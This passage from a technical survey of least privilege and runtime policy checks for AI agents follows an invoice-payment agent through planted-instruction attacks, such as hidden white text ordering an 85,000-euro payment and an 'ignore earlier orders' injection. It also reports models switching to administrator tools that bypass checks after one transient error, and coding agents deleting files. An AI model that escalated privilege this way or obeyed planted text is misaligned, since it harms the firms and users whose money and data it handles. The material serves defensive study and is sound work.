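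- Anyone who can change an account number on the supplier list can receive the payments. The agent must therefore have no write access to the list, and neither should anything that acts on the agent's requests.
- An attacker can use up the day's 50,000 euros early and delay every genuine payment.

The 50,000 figure also depends on who enforces the limits. If only the firm's own software enforces them, a thief with a copy of the bank key can bypass them by going directly to the bank, and the worst loss is 6 million again. The limits have to be enforced by the bank or by a broker that is the only holder of the key.

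A daily limit also has to be high enough to cover the agent's normal payments. With 400 invoices over about 20 working days, the agent pays about 20 a day, so a 50,000-euro limit allows an average of 2,500 euros per invoice. If the firm's average invoice is 4,200 euros, a normal day's payments total 84,000 euros and the limit will delay legitimate ones. The firm would then have to raise the limit and accept a larger possible loss, or pay some invoices another way.

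### Estimating what a task needs

The limits above were easy to choose because the invoice agent does the same job every day. For other agents, someone has to estimate N, usually from logs of past runs, the user's request or an administrator's rules. Each of these estimates can be too broad or too narrow.

| Basis of the estimate | What it may leave out | What it may wrongly include |
|---|---|---|
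| Past logs | Operations that are rare or that the logs missed | Operations the agent performed but did not need |
| The user's request | Steps the user did not think to mention | Broad readings of vague wording |
| An administrator's rules | Work that began after someone wrote the rules | Privileges for every task the agent might get, during each task |

Logs show the permissions used in past runs (U), and those runs may have been unusual. Moazen and colleagues treat these permissions as a proposal for a developer to review, because a step may take a different path next time. Logs can also be incomplete. Moazen and colleagues compared their observations with those of GitHub's monitoring tool, excluding permissions to read public data. The two agreed on 27 jobs, but in three others GitHub's tool missed a permission that the job had used.

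For ordinary software, reading the code is an alternative to reading logs for finding which permissions a job needs. Moazen and colleagues compared their observations with the output of a code analysis tool in 46 cases, each a component in a particular job. The two matched in 33. In three cases the code analysis missed a permission that the job used, so enforcing its result would have broken the job. In ten it listed permissions that the researchers had not observed. Six of these entries were wrong for that purpose because the component used a separate token. The other four could be needed under different circumstances, so the logs may have been too narrow. For an agent, this kind of analysis covers the tools but not the agent's plan for using them.

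The user's request is the only one of the three sources that changes with the task. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that an agent's privileges have to be predicted from the request, which is difficult because requests are often vague and the text an agent has collected along the way may come from an attacker. It is safer to estimate N before the agent reads anything from outside. Otherwise, an attacker could use an invoice to request the privileges they want to exploit. Vague requests are still a problem. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off-limits, so a coding agent has to infer it. In one of the paper's tasks, three of four coding products deleted an old settings file.

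An administrator's rules have the advantage that nothing in an invoice the agent reads can change them. They suit repetitive work, but rules that cover every task of a general-purpose assistant grant more privilege than nearly all of those tasks need.

A fourth method is to experiment. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a test for the permissions that a coding agent's written rules request:

1. Run the task with every requested permission and keep the result.
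2. Remove one permission and run the same task again from the original files, with the same model settings and the same instructions.
3. Apply the same functional tests to both results. If the restricted run also passes, the agent did not need that permission.
4. Repeat for each of the other permissions.

When a permission is removed to test whether a task needs it, the agent may notice that an operation fails and find another way, which shows that a weaker grant is enough. But testing permissions one at a time can mislead. If either of two permissions would do, removing each one separately makes both look unnecessary, even though removing both stops the work. A model's output also varies between runs, so a single pass or failure may be chance. A firm can't repeat real payments to find out which privileges they needed, so it would have to run the test on a copy of its systems.

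### When there is no single smallest grant

All of these methods look for one smallest set of privileges. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) tested whether one exists, using Microsoft's and Google's published tables of which permissions allow which operations. Xu calls a grant, or set of permissions, minimal if it is sufficient for the task and no other sufficient grant allows only part of what it allows. For 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business data, there were at least two minimal grants, each allowing something the other did not. The same was true of 3.2% of tasks built around Google's resources.

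For example, more than one permission is enough to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's database service. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including writes. Another is read-only but allows 565 operations across 27 services. An organisation worried about damage to its data would choose the read-only permission, while one worried about leaks might choose the permission that allows fewer operations.

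Vendors' risk ratings don't always help with this choice. Microsoft gives the same risk level, 4, to two permissions that are each enough to list and create certain access grants, although one gives access to 355 endpoints (the addresses at which a program can request an operation) and the other to 11.

Xu generated the tasks from the tables' structure, so the percentages don't show how often working agents encounter the problem. Xu also asked six leading models to choose from lists that mixed minimal and larger grants. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures: the number of operations, the number of writes, the services reached and the administrative functions. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant.

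### Setting limits for an agent nobody can predict

NIST asked in its concept paper how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will do. None of the methods above can calculate N in advance for such an agent. The agent's owner can still decide what it must never be able to do and how large a loss would be tolerable.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose three boundaries on an agent's privileges. The baseline is a small set of privileges that the agent always holds. The envelope, which the owner sets beforehand, is the most the agent may obtain when a task turns out to need more. The ceiling is a set of operations and combinations that the organisation forbids. For the GitHub assistant, the baseline might let it read issues in two public repositories, and the envelope might let it read and change code in all 50 repositories the user works with. The ceiling might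 forbid it to delete a repository.

With these boundaries, the owner doesn't have to predict which repository the next task will need. But the owner should calculate the blast radius from the envelope, not the baseline, because an attacker who redirects the agent can make it request more privilege. The proposal therefore also limits how much extra privilege the agent can hold and for how long.

The proposal's ceiling includes a rule that Meta published in 2025. Within one session, an agent should not combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something outside. The invoice agent does, since it reads outsiders' invoices, sees the firm's purchase records and pays money. To comply, the firm could have one agent read the invoice, with no access to the records or the bank, and pass on only an account number, an amount and a reference in a fixed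 format. Ordinary software would then check these against the purchase records and the supplier list before anything reaches the payment tool. A planted instruction can still put a false number in one of the fields, but the checks will usually catch it.

Withdrawing a privilege doesn't undo this kind of combination, because what the agent has read stays in its context. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa therefore keep the restriction in place until the session ends and the software discards the context. Their design is still a proposal, which they illustrate with a short simulation using parameters they picked for clarity. The design's guarantees hold only if the agent has no way to act without going through the component that issues credentials.

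### How much excess people grant

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), the best-known measurement of excess privilege, found that 99.8% of 447,238 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. The researchers collected the workflows from 213,854 repositories, using activity records up to July 2021. At that time GitHub gave every workflow write access to its repository unless the developer set narrower permissions. Only 900 workflows (0.2%) contained any permission setting, and 62% of those were set to read-only access.

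The figure is therefore a count of developers who left a default in place. Koishybayev and colleagues did not work out what each workflow needed, but reasoned that testing and publishing code should not usually require permission to change it. Their sample may contain more exceptions than usual, because they found repositories through events that GitHub's automated account had generated, which favours workflows that act on the repository. The study is good evidence that almost nobody changes a permissive default, but it doesn't show that 99.8% of workflows could do without write access.

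Later studies use different definitions and report lower figures. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found no explicit permissions in 71.2% of the workflows it covered. The samples also differ, so the fall from 99.8% may not be a trend.

Moazen and colleagues came closer to comparing G with N. They counted a job as over-privileged if at least one of its steps did not need all of the job's permissions, and estimated that 46.3% of 12,915 jobs from popular repositories met this definition. The true share could be higher, because their database listed the permissions of at least two steps for only 48.1% of the jobs. But the definition also includes harmless excess. They ran 39 of the over-privileged jobs and confirmed excess in 38, but in only 14 when they left out permissions to read what was already public.

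Cloud accounts show a larger gap between the privileges granted (G) and those used (U). Microsoft reported in 2023 that identities in the cloud systems it analysed used only 1% of their permissions (cited by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa). Some of the other 99% may be needed for emergencies, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells tools for managing permissions. The forgotten agents that Arrakis found are a more extreme case because they used none of their privileges.

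Most of these counts cover scripts and cloud accounts, which are easier to study than agents. There is little reason to expect agents to get narrower privileges, because the same people set them up on the same platforms, and an agent's needs are harder to estimate.

### Whether models choose the weaker tool

When an agent has more privilege than it needs, how much it uses depends on the model. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench, which has 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including business, healthcare and databases. Each scenario gives the model a task and six tools, three with lower privilege and three with higher. Any one of the six can complete the task, so a model has no good reason to choose a more powerful one. Two models and then human reviewers checked that each tool was sufficient. One of those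 two models, GPT-5.2, was also tested on the benchmark.

In the test, the first call to each weaker tool returns a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as an unavailable server, and a second call succeeds. The more powerful tools work on the first call. A model fails if, within five turns, it calls a more powerful tool before trying all three weaker ones.

Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small models failed most often, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and Llama-3.1-8B at 55.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed in less than 10%.

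Errors caused much of this. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool on its first attempt in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In one scenario, a model had to enrol a student in a biology course. When the normal enrolment tool reported that it was briefly unavailable, the model used an administrator's tool that bypassed every check. An invoice agent with an emergency payment tool might likewise use it whenever the bank's ordinary service is down for a minute.

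*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separately tests how a model picks a skill, which is a set of written instructions for a kind of task, and how it picks tools for a skill it has been assigned. Ten models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the 600 skill choices and 45.2% to 66.6% of the 1,543 tool choices. These rates are higher than most in ToolPrivBench, but the scoring is stricter. Li and colleagues count a tool choice as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even one with no more power than the rest. They also count empty or unreadable answers as failures, and these account for 22.8 percentage points of GPT-5.4's 66.6% failure rate on tool choices.

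AuthBench has a coding model list the read, write and execute permissions a task will need before work begins. This tests how well the model estimates the privilege needed (N), whereas ToolPrivBench and FORTIS test what a model selects when the privilege granted (G) is too large. Xu notes that all three benchmarks score models against a smallest answer that the designers fixed in advance, but real permission systems do not always have a smallest answer.

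### Training models to prefer less privilege

General safety training doesn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with an existing method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Scores for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5% for one model and from 41.9% to 6.7% for the other. But over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in the first model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the second. This makes sense because none of the requests in ToolPrivBench is harmful, so the models have nothing to refuse.

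They then trained three small Qwen models for least privilege. Each model first learned from 1,994 worked examples in which an agent compares the tools and keeps to the weaker ones. It then practised on 1,199 new tasks, earning 1 point for finishing with weaker tools and losing 1 point for using a more powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones. After training, Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged use fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the best of the three models reached 18.9%. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. The largest loss on any general test was about 4%, in a test of tool use.

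The training tasks did not overlap with the test tasks but followed the same design, including weaker tools that fail once and then work. The models may partly have learned to retry after a single failure, which would help less with real tools that fail for longer or in other ways. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, extended the approach to agents that run commands. According to a later study by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, Tu and Tu reported that a written instruction to use little privilege works better on a model after such training.

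### Telling models to prefer less privilege, and showing them which tools have more

Writing an instruction takes much less work than training a model. Yang and colleagues told models to prefer minimal permissions and to retry at the same permission level before moving to a higher one. They found these instructions helped, but less after failures.

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues repeated the test in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* A model that should prefer less privilege may not know which tools have less, so they added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", with higher numbers for more powerful tools. They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions: no hint, labels, the instruction, both together, and a control in which the label gave a typical response time instead.

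A drop in ToolPrivBench's failure rate can be misleading, because the rate doesn't count the use of a more powerful tool once the model has tried each weaker one, even though a second call to a weaker tool would have worked. The researchers therefore also counted the scenarios that a model finished using only weaker tools. The table gives both results for the five larger models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of scenarios in which the model moved to a more powerful tool too early, and the second is the percentage it finished using only weaker tools.

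| Model | No hint | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 / 18.8 | 19.1 / 21.5 | 9.9 / 39.5 | 2.9 / 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 / 3.9 | 5.7 / 5.7 | 5.0 / 18.8 | 0.9 / 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 / 5.5 | 5.5 / 14.2 | 3.9 / 19.9 | 1.7 / 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 50.9 | 2.4 / 52.4 | 1.5 / 68.9 | 0.0 / 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 / 11.9 | 1.1 / 14.7 | 0.7 / 30.0 | 0.9 / 20.0 |

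Labels alone mostly delayed the switch to a more powerful tool. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without a hint, it switched to a more powerful tool after one error. With labels, it tried all three weaker tools, got an error from each, and then used the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first weaker tool, which worked. Much of the difference is probably due to the instruction to retry, which the labels don't include.

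The control condition did not reduce early use of powerful tools in any model, so the effect comes from the privilege information in the labels. In a smaller test, two models kept most of the improvement when 30% of the privilege values were replaced with random numbers. The method therefore tolerates small mistakes, but the result also suggests that an attacker who can edit tool descriptions could make a dangerous tool look low-privilege. The labels therefore need to come from a source the agent's inputs can't change.

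Claude Sonnet 4.6 had low completion rates for a different reason. It often stopped and reported the problem after each of the three weaker tools had failed once. That would usually be the right response for a payments agent, but the benchmark counts it as unfinished work. With labels, Llama-3.1-8B called nonexistent tools more often, and the share of scenarios it completed fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, despite its apparent improvement.

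The results for individual models are less certain than the overall pattern. Without hints, Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate was 12.9% in this study and 55.9% in the original, and DeepSeek-v3.2's was 18.6% in this study and 31.8% in the original. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues note differences in settings, tool order and hosting, and they ran each condition only once. Their labels separated weaker from more powerful tools perfectly in every scenario, but a firm labelling its own tools may not be as accurate. Both studies used simulated tools and models that newer versions have since replaced.

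Even with labels and the instruction together, Qwen3.5-397B used a more powerful tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios. Neither measure changes G, so the blast radius stays the same, and an attacker can use text planted in an invoice to argue against the instruction. A firm that knows the weaker tools are enough can remove the others, so that the model cannot choose them. Labels and instructions are most useful for tools that a firm cannot remove because some tasks need them.

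## Checking each action while the agent runs

Limits on an agent's privileges work only if the system enforces them when the agent acts. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical system that applies them only at start-up. An organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account details with internal tools. It adds a scheduling component from another company without a thorough review and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over the component. The agent keeps reusing the original "allow" decisions, so the attacker can call account-management functions that should require a new check for each request. Because the organisation has not properly separated its agents, the attacker also reaches the ones that handle billing and refunds.

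The decision at start-up may have been correct when it was made, but it became wrong when the attacker took over the component, and there was no later check. A start-up check also has too little information. When the invoice agent starts work in the morning, it has not yet proposed any payments, so the check can establish only that the agent is allowed to make payments, not whether it is allowed to make a particular one.

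Complete mediation is the rule that a system must check every access. Like least privilege, it comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents by requiring a separate decision for each tool call, including calls that only read. In their view, the check has to establish whose authority the agent is using and whether the content that prompted the action should be allowed to trigger the use of that authority. The Five Eyes agencies likewise recommend that a central policy decision point check each action. This component compares the request with the rules and returns a decision, which a policy enforcement point in the path of the call carries out.

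### The checking loop

The loop below replaces the step in which the firm's software simply runs whatever tool call the model returns.

```
repeat until the task ends:
    call     = the model's next proposed tool call
    decision = check agent identity, tool, arguments and
               the source of each argument against the policy
    if decision is ALLOW:     run the call, give the model the result
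    if decision is ESCALATE:  hold the call until a person decides
    otherwise:                refuse, give the model the reason
    log the call, the decision and the result
```

The check has to run outside the model, where text in an invoice cannot change how it works. If the check fails to run properly, the action has to be refused. In the experiments in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), one setup sends each request to an external policy program and refuses the request if the program's answer is missing or malformed. Another setup, which uses tokens tied to a private key, accepted the valid request and rejected seven kinds of misuse, including a stolen token, a replayed proof and an action outside the task.

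The table shows how two payment requests from the invoice agent move through the loop. One is to pay invoice 2231, and the other is to make the 85,000-euro payment ordered in the white text.

| What the component checks | Invoice 2231 | White text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Invoice agent, valid token | Invoice agent, valid token |
| Tool | `make_payment` | `make_payment` |
| Amount | 4,200 euros, matches a purchase order | 85,000 euros, matches no order and exceeds the limit |
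| Source of the account number | The firm's supplier list | The text of the invoice |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

Both requests use the same identity and tool, so checking only those would allow both. The requests differ in the amount and the source of the account number. An attacker who knew the limit could ask for 9,800 euros and cite a real purchase order for that amount, and then only the account number would distinguish the request from a legitimate one.

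The component cannot rely on the model to report where an account number came from, because the model may already be following the attacker's instructions. It has to record the source of each value when a tool returns it, or look up the supplier's account itself. The policy could escalate unclear cases to a person, such as an invoice for 4,650 euros against an order for 4,200, which might reflect a legitimate price change.

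The loop protects only calls that pass through it, so it doesn't cover tools that run on the model provider's servers or orders sent with a stolen key.

### Rules over a tool's arguments

The simplest policy lists the calls an agent may make. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that checks the name and arguments of each tool call against such rules. A rule for the invoice agent might look like this:

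```
allow make_payment
when  payee_account in [the firm's supplier accounts]
and   amount_eur <= 10000
```

Progent applies rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, and blocks a call that matches no rule. This decision doesn't use a model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result. By default, Progent sends the agent an error message with an explanation of the refusal and an instruction to continue with the user's task.

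A person can write the rules for an agent that does one job. For a general assistant, Progent has a language model write a policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. The model can then propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one blocked. If it doesn't, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, the change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes more permissions than it adds.

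Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy model proposes adding three tools, which requires approval. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the policy narrows automatically to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If this leads the policy model to add the email-sending tool, the solver classifies the change as an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

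Progent assumes that the user is honest and that the attacker can plant text but cannot alter the agent's model or system prompt. It does not stop attacks that use only allowed calls, such as a false invoice from a supplier on the list, or attacks that only change what the agent tells the user. Its rules also apply to each call separately, so they cannot cap a day's total payments. The firm would need a separate counter to enforce its 50,000-euro daily limit.

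### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, gives the checking component the source of every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, describes how it works. Applied to the invoice agent, the steps would be:

1. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The plan is to read the invoice, extract its reference and amount, look up the purchase order, and pay the supplier.
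2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs information from the invoice, a second model reads the text and returns values. This quarantined model cannot send instructions back to the planning model.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy receives the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

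The white text cannot add a payment to the plan, because the plan was complete before any model read the invoice, but it can still make the quarantined model return a false account number or amount. The policy can block any payment whose account number came from the invoice. The amount has to come from the invoice, so the policy must check it against the purchase order.

CaMeL assumes that someone has written good policies and that the planner can work out the steps from the request alone. The task in Alice's email would be difficult because its steps depend on text the planner may not see. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also notes that the restricted Python keeps features of the full language that make it hard to prove, before a plan runs, where information can flow.

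A coarser way to track information is to label whole components instead of individual values. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAGENT, a system in which an administrator gives each agent, tool and database fixed security labels. SEAGENT records how information moves between them as a graph, and policies state which paths to allow, block or refer to the user. Because the graph can span several agents and rounds of conversation, SEAGENT can catch an agent that asks a more privileged one to act for it. A check on single tool calls might miss this, because the privileged agent is allowed to make the call.

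Component labels are less useful when genuine and harmful actions follow the same path. Every payment the invoice agent makes begins with an outsider's invoice and ends at the bank, so a rule based only on those two points must treat all payments alike. SEAGENT's threat model also assumes that the tools come from a trusted source and that an agent exceeds its task only when an attacker prompts it. It therefore excludes the agent's own mistakes, such as misreading an amount.

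Ji and colleagues also show why they prefer a check outside the model. They tested SecAlign, a method of training models to resist planted instructions, in a simulated smart home. The homeowner asked the agent to read messages from guests, and the researchers added an instruction to ignore earlier orders and open the front door. They report that the attack remained highly feasible despite the training.

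### Showing the model only the tools it needs next

Hiding a tool prevents the model from calling it at all, provided the software also rejects calls to hidden tools. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, sort tools into low-risk ones that only read and high-risk ones that change something. At each step the agent proposes its next calls, and AgenTRIM responds in one of three ways:

- If the agent proposes only low-risk tools, it keeps access to all the low-risk tools.
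- If it proposes only high-risk tools, it gets access to just those.
- If it proposes a mixture, it gets the low-risk tools and has to propose the others again later.

A language model then judges each high-risk call, using a short summary of the task's progress. Protection against planted instructions depends largely on this judge, because an agent that has read the white text and proposes only `make_payment` will get access to that tool. The judge does not receive the agent's reasoning, but the summary draws on tool outputs, so an attacker's text may still influence the judge.

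AgenTRIM also tests the tools before deployment and rewrites their descriptions to match what the tools do. This counters attackers who hide instructions in a tool's description. The success rate fell to zero in tests of such attacks that tried to make the agent call additional tools.

Risk-aware causal gating instead uses a written contract for each tool. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, have each contract state what the tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is, and which facts must be true before the agent may see it. For the invoice agent, `make_payment` might require the fact `payee_confirmed`. The system searches for the sequence of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest score:

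score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to a route's total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. A route's score is its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, and the system prefers the lowest score. The operator sets λ higher to accept more extra steps in exchange for less risk. For example, a one-step route with a high-risk tool scores 1 + 4λ and a safe six-step route scores 6, so the system prefers the safe route when λ is above 1.25. It then exposes the next tool on the chosen route, unless that tool is risky and its required facts are missing. If they are, the system looks for a tool that can establish them, such as a confirmation step. If no such tool exists, it exposes nothing risky and asks for help.

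The design depends on where those facts come from. A user's confirmation or a check against the supplier list may set `payee_confirmed`, but text from an invoice must not. Iyer and Suresh Babu show that the defence fails if planted text can set such a fact. Once the gate has exposed a tool, it doesn't check the tool's arguments. The invoice agent needs `make_payment` for every genuine invoice, so the white text could still change the account number once the tool is available. Gating is therefore much better suited to an agent that summarises email and never needs to send any.

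### Having the service check the user's task

All these checks normally run on the firm's side. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose moving the check to the services the agent calls. Their system, PAuth, sends the user's signed task to every service involved, and each service works out for itself which calls the task requires.

In PAuth's main example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account. An OAuth permission can let the agent make transfers, but it cannot specify this amount because nobody knows the balance yet. Under PAuth, a language model at Chase translates the task into a short program, and ordinary software turns the program into a rule that allows a transfer of a quarter of the Citi balance to the user's Citi account. Citi signs the balance it returns, so the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is 400 dollars, Chase accepts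 a payment of 100 dollars but asks the user about a payment of 101 dollars.

This is narrower than a spending limit. Sharma and colleagues point out that a $500 limit does not mean an agent may pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. For the invoice agent, the bank's rule could require the account number and amount to match signed values from the firm's supplier list and purchase records.

PAuth requires each service to have a language model that translates tasks correctly and to be honest about its own data. It also requires the user to review every task carefully before submitting it. Each service must keep sessions separate, or an agent could reuse a call from another session. If a service does not adopt PAuth, an organisation can run the check in a proxy that holds the OAuth tokens, but the protection then depends on the proxy.

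### Blocked attacks and completed tasks

Each defence needs one score for attacks and another for completed work, because an agent that refuses every request is safe from planted instructions but useless. AgentDojo, which several of these studies use, has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, and 629 attack cases that plant instructions in what the tools return. ASB covers ten kinds of agent. RiskGate comes from Iyer and Suresh Babu. PAuth's own benchmark, AuthBench, is unrelated to the AuthBench that tests whether coding models can predict permissions.

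| Design | Test and model | Successful attacks, before and after | Tasks completed without an attack | Delay and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same | None given |
| Progent | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% to 3.9% | About the same | None given |
| AgenTRIM | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 24.3% to 2.3% | 71.1% to 77.1% | About 1.8 times the delay, twice the cost |
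| Causal gating | RiskGate, seven models | 25% to 0% | 100% before and after | 17% more tokens |
| PAuth | AuthBench, mainly GPT-4.1 | None of 634 unauthorised calls got through | 71% with the original wording, 100% with clearer wording | $0.002 to $0.038 per task at each service |

The results are easier to compare within a row than between rows. Progent and AgenTRIM both used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but the unprotected agent followed 39.9% of the attacks in Progent's tests and 24.3% in AgenTRIM's. Shi and colleagues also left out two attack tasks that promote a different hotel, because they consider such attacks outside Progent's scope.

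Progent's 1.0% mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the policies. It does not test the solver's guarantee, because Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When people reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of the updates needed approval. Progent also lowered the attack success rate for agents that were already more resistant, from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% with Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist planted instructions.

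Most of the attacks that still succeeded against AgenTRIM came from one planted instruction, which told the agent to visit a website. It worked about half the time, because AgenTRIM treats reading a web page as low-risk and does not send it to the judge. However, an agent can leak data in the address it requests. A firm could label web access as high-risk, but Betser and colleagues found that the agent completed fewer tasks as they moved more tools into that category. When they labelled every tool low-risk, successful attacks rose sharply. In tests with two other models, AgenTRIM cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 35.9% to 2.9% with GPT-4o-mini and from 49.2% to 4.3% with Llama 3.3 70B, and the share of tasks completed changed by about two percentage points or less.

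An agent completes more tasks with AgenTRIM than without it, probably because AgenTRIM divides work into short steps and keeps a summary of progress, which helps an agent that would otherwise repeat the same call. When Betser and colleagues removed the summary, task completion fell significantly. The gain therefore doesn't show that restricting tools makes agents more capable.

The 0% for causal gating follows almost directly from the design, because the model could not call a tool that the system had hidden. With the older filter used for comparison, which ignores risk, all seven models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, made the harmful call in exactly 25% of trials. That filter exposed the dangerous tool in the same share of trials, so the test measured the filters more than the models. In a separate test with a simple program in place of a model, setting λ to 0.5 led the system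 to choose dangerous shortcuts that its own gate then blocked, and the share of completed tasks fell from 100% to 89%.

PAuth's result depends heavily on how requests are worded. In 29 of the 100 original tasks, the request left out a detail or referred to another document, so the service had to ask the user. Sharma and colleagues then rewrote the tasks to include what was missing. They also constructed the 634 unauthorised calls themselves, by changing amounts or recipients, choosing other tools or skipping conditions, so the test does not measure how often a planted instruction would fool an agent. They tested GPT-5-Mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on parts of the benchmark, and all three translated every task correctly. The cost is low, between 1.60 and 30.40 dollars a month if the firm treated each of its 400 monthly invoices as a task for the bank and the purchase system.

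Ji and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded against SEAGENT in their tests, which included AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. SEAGENT completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, with similar delay. In tests with several agents, it used over 38% fewer tokens. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that separates tools from one another, completed up to 34% fewer tasks than the unprotected agent.

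By comparison, CaMeL appears to be slow and to complete few tasks. Betser and colleagues put it among the designs with few successful attacks but describe its task completion as very low. They estimate that CaMeL and another design, AgentArmor, take roughly three to nine times as long as an unprotected agent. The comparison is only approximate, because they took these figures from other papers that used different models and were promoting a competing design.

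Checking an agent's calls doesn't have to slow it down. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), policy checks shortened the test runs by 208 seconds because the agent made fewer exploratory calls. Filtering the content the agent read added 3,219 seconds, largely because the agent kept retrying, and reduced unsafe behaviour from planted instructions by only 44%. Betser and colleagues also found that a detector for planted instructions reduced successful attacks to 5.0% but lowered the share of tasks completed from 71.1% to 40.6%.

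A low success rate can still be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.0% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. At 2.3%, it would take 30. Real attempts are not independent, and a benchmark average is not the probability that a particular attack will succeed, but an attacker can easily send many invoices. For payments, the firm should therefore put more weight on fixed limits that apply to every call than on small differences between these percentages. The newer models now in use may give different results from GPT-4o, both with and without a defence.

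### When the attacker influences the policy

These designs need a correct statement of what the agent is supposed to do, and an attacker may be able to influence that statement. If a planted instruction shapes the policy, the checking component will allow the attacker's payment and record it as authorised. This is probably the most serious objection to policies that software derives from a request.

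Shi and colleagues tested Progent with a policy set before the agent read anything from outside and left unchanged for the whole task. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 2.5%, so most of Progent's protection does not depend on later policy updates.

Some tasks need policy updates, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's results could lead Progent to loosen its policy. The revised version of Progent addresses this by requiring approval for every expansion, so the protection depends on whoever approves. Shi and colleagues tried attacks that told the policy model to permit extra tools, again with automatic approval, and successful attacks increased only marginally. An approver who understood the task should do better than automatic approval, although people often approve requests without reading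 them closely.

PAuth has the same weakness earlier in the process. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an agent should replace vague references with specific values before it submits the task. An agent told to "pay the attached invoice" might copy the account number from the white text into the task, and every service would then derive its rules from the attacker's number. Only the user can catch this, by reviewing the final wording, and a user who reviews 20 invoices a day may miss one wrong account number.

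None of this helps if the request comes from someone without authority. Progent and PAuth assume an honest user, whereas Ji and colleagues count a malicious user as one of five routes of attack. The firm needs rules that no request can change. Progent supports these as generic policies, which it applies before the task's policy, and any call they forbid stays forbidden.

The invoice agent can rely almost entirely on such fixed rules. For a general assistant they would be too broad, so the objection still applies there. Even then, an attacker who manipulates the policy can do only what the fixed rules allow.

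### Agents that click instead of calling tools

A computer-use agent operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard, as a person does. It might pay an invoice by clicking a position on the bank's website, and a rule about `payee_account` cannot apply to a click. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent does not work with such agents. They suggest that future policies could restrict clicks to one region of the screen, but what a button does cannot be determined from its region, and the same button can approve any payment.

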